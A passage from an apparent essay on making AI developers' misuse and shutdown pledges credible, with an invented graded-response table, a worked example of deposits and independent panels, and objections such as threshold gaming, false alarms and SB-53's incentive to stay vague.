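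Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry's control of the body that regulates it. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a small company can, and officials who depend on the leading developers for expertise may come to share their views. But Amodei's rules are for leading developers, and the waiting period would most burden whichever company had just built the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. The objection is therefore stronger against the details than against the plan as a whole. It would be right if the law defined "leading" so broadly that it caught new competitors, or let the developers choose their own evaluators. To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that a third party with different interests, such as a trade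 union, watch both the company and the regulator.

### Rewriting a vague pledge

Here is an invented pledge of a familiar kind: "If our models are seriously misused, we will take appropriate action, up to and including shutting them down." A graded version might look like this.

| Trigger | Response | Who decides | Time limit | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff confirm that a customer used the model for a listed offense | End that customer's access and tell the police about serious crimes | The abuse team | 24 hours | Quarterly totals of confirmed cases and bans |
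| The same trick defeats the safeguards in 50 unrelated accounts within a week | Switch off the affected ability for all but approved users | The security manager on duty | 12 hours | Public notice within three days |
| Company or outside testers show that a trick gives serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, beyond what other available models give | Suspend the model for 72 hours and offer an older one | Nobody: the suspension is automatic | 6 hours | The regulator at once, the public within three days |
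| The flaw remains after 72 hours | Keep the model off until outside testers confirm a repair | Three people who own no shares | A new decision every 14 days | Published reasons for each decision |

The new version promises less, since it never commits the company to a permanent shutdown. To see how each change affects whether the threat is believed, suppose the 72-hour suspension brings the developer a benefit of 5 and costs it 8. Acting would leave the developer 3 worse off, so it would rather not. Now suppose it has also deposited 10 with a bank and will forfeit the money if an arbitrator finds that it broke the pledge.

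The arbitrator can do so only if outsiders learn about the flaw, agree that the pledge covers it, and can show that the company waited too long. Suppose that under the vague pledge the chances of these are 50%, 20% and 20%, which together give a 2% chance that the company loses the deposit. A duty to report raises the chance of learning about the flaw to 80%, a precise trigger raises the chance of agreement to 80%, and a deadline raises the chance of proving delay to 90%.

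| Pledge | Chance of losing the deposit | Expected loss from doing nothing | Does the developer suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 2% | 0.2 | No |
| With a precise trigger | 8% | 0.8 | No |
| With a deadline as well | 36% | 3.6 | Yes, narrowly |
| With a duty to report as well | 58% | 5.8 | Yes |

The precise trigger achieves little without a deadline, because the developer can say that it is still investigating. Without the deposit or some other penalty, every figure in the third column would be zero, however well the developer had drafted the pledge. Under the same rules, the deposit would have to be about 122 for the developer to accept the net loss of 70 from withdrawing the model for good.

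Another approach is to give the decision to a panel whose members own no shares. Suppose 6 of the 8 lost in a suspension is the owners' profit and 2 is disruption to customers. The panel would weigh the benefit of 5 against only the disruption of 2, so it would keep the model off even without a deposit. People can believe this to the extent that they trust the owners not to interfere with the panel.

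None of these changes would frighten a misuser who can switch to another model. He should believe the ban in the first row, and the rest of the pledge protects the public whether or not he believes it.

### Objections to precise promises

People can work around a precise rule. If the second step begins at 50 accounts, an organized group will try to stay at 49, and a manager who dreads the publicity may find reasons to count two accounts as one. Staying just below the threshold is a version of the salami tactics that worried Dulles's critics. The panel could have the power to act below the threshold, so that the company must respond at 50 accounts but can't use a lower count as an excuse to wait. Outside testers also help because a manager can't stop them from confirming a flaw. The conditions for a suspension have to be the hardest to meet, since some people would like to provoke one.

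Misusers may also learn from published thresholds what the company tolerates. This risk is greater with a pledge whose only step is a shutdown, because everything short of the line goes unpunished, than with a pyramid, in which even the first confirmed offense leads to a ban. The company can also publish its responses without explaining how it detects offenders. If publishing a threshold would help criminals, the company could instead give it to an auditor in a sealed document, and the auditor could later confirm that the company had followed it, though ordinary users and journalists would have to trust the auditor.

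Automatic rules misfire more often than their accuracy suggests. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one day in 1,000, and an alarm detects 95% of emergencies but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days it would cause about ten false suspensions and at most one justified one. At a loss of 8 each, the false suspensions would together harm the developer nearly as much as a permanent withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues add that staff who hear many false alarms begin to ignore alarms. Requiring a separate test that rejected 95% of false alarms would reduce false suspensions to about one every 2,000 days. The extra test takes time, which is why the invented pledge allows six hours.

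The best argument for vagueness is that nobody can list every kind of misuse in advance, and a developer that follows its list too closely may do nothing about a danger it didn't foresee. Ayres and Braithwaite also saw some value in uncertainty, because a company that faces many possible penalties has trouble working out which it will suffer, which lets the regulator bluff. That helps more when the worst penalty is terrible, as it was in 1954, than when it is the loss of an account. A developer can keep the useful part of vagueness by promising a minimum response to known dangers and reserving the right to do more.

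Developers also have a selfish reason to stay vague. SB-53 fines a company for breaking its own published framework, so a company that makes precise promises is easier to fine. The law was meant to make promises binding, but it can lead companies to promise less. Legislators could correct this by requiring every framework to include triggers, deadlines and a named decision-maker.
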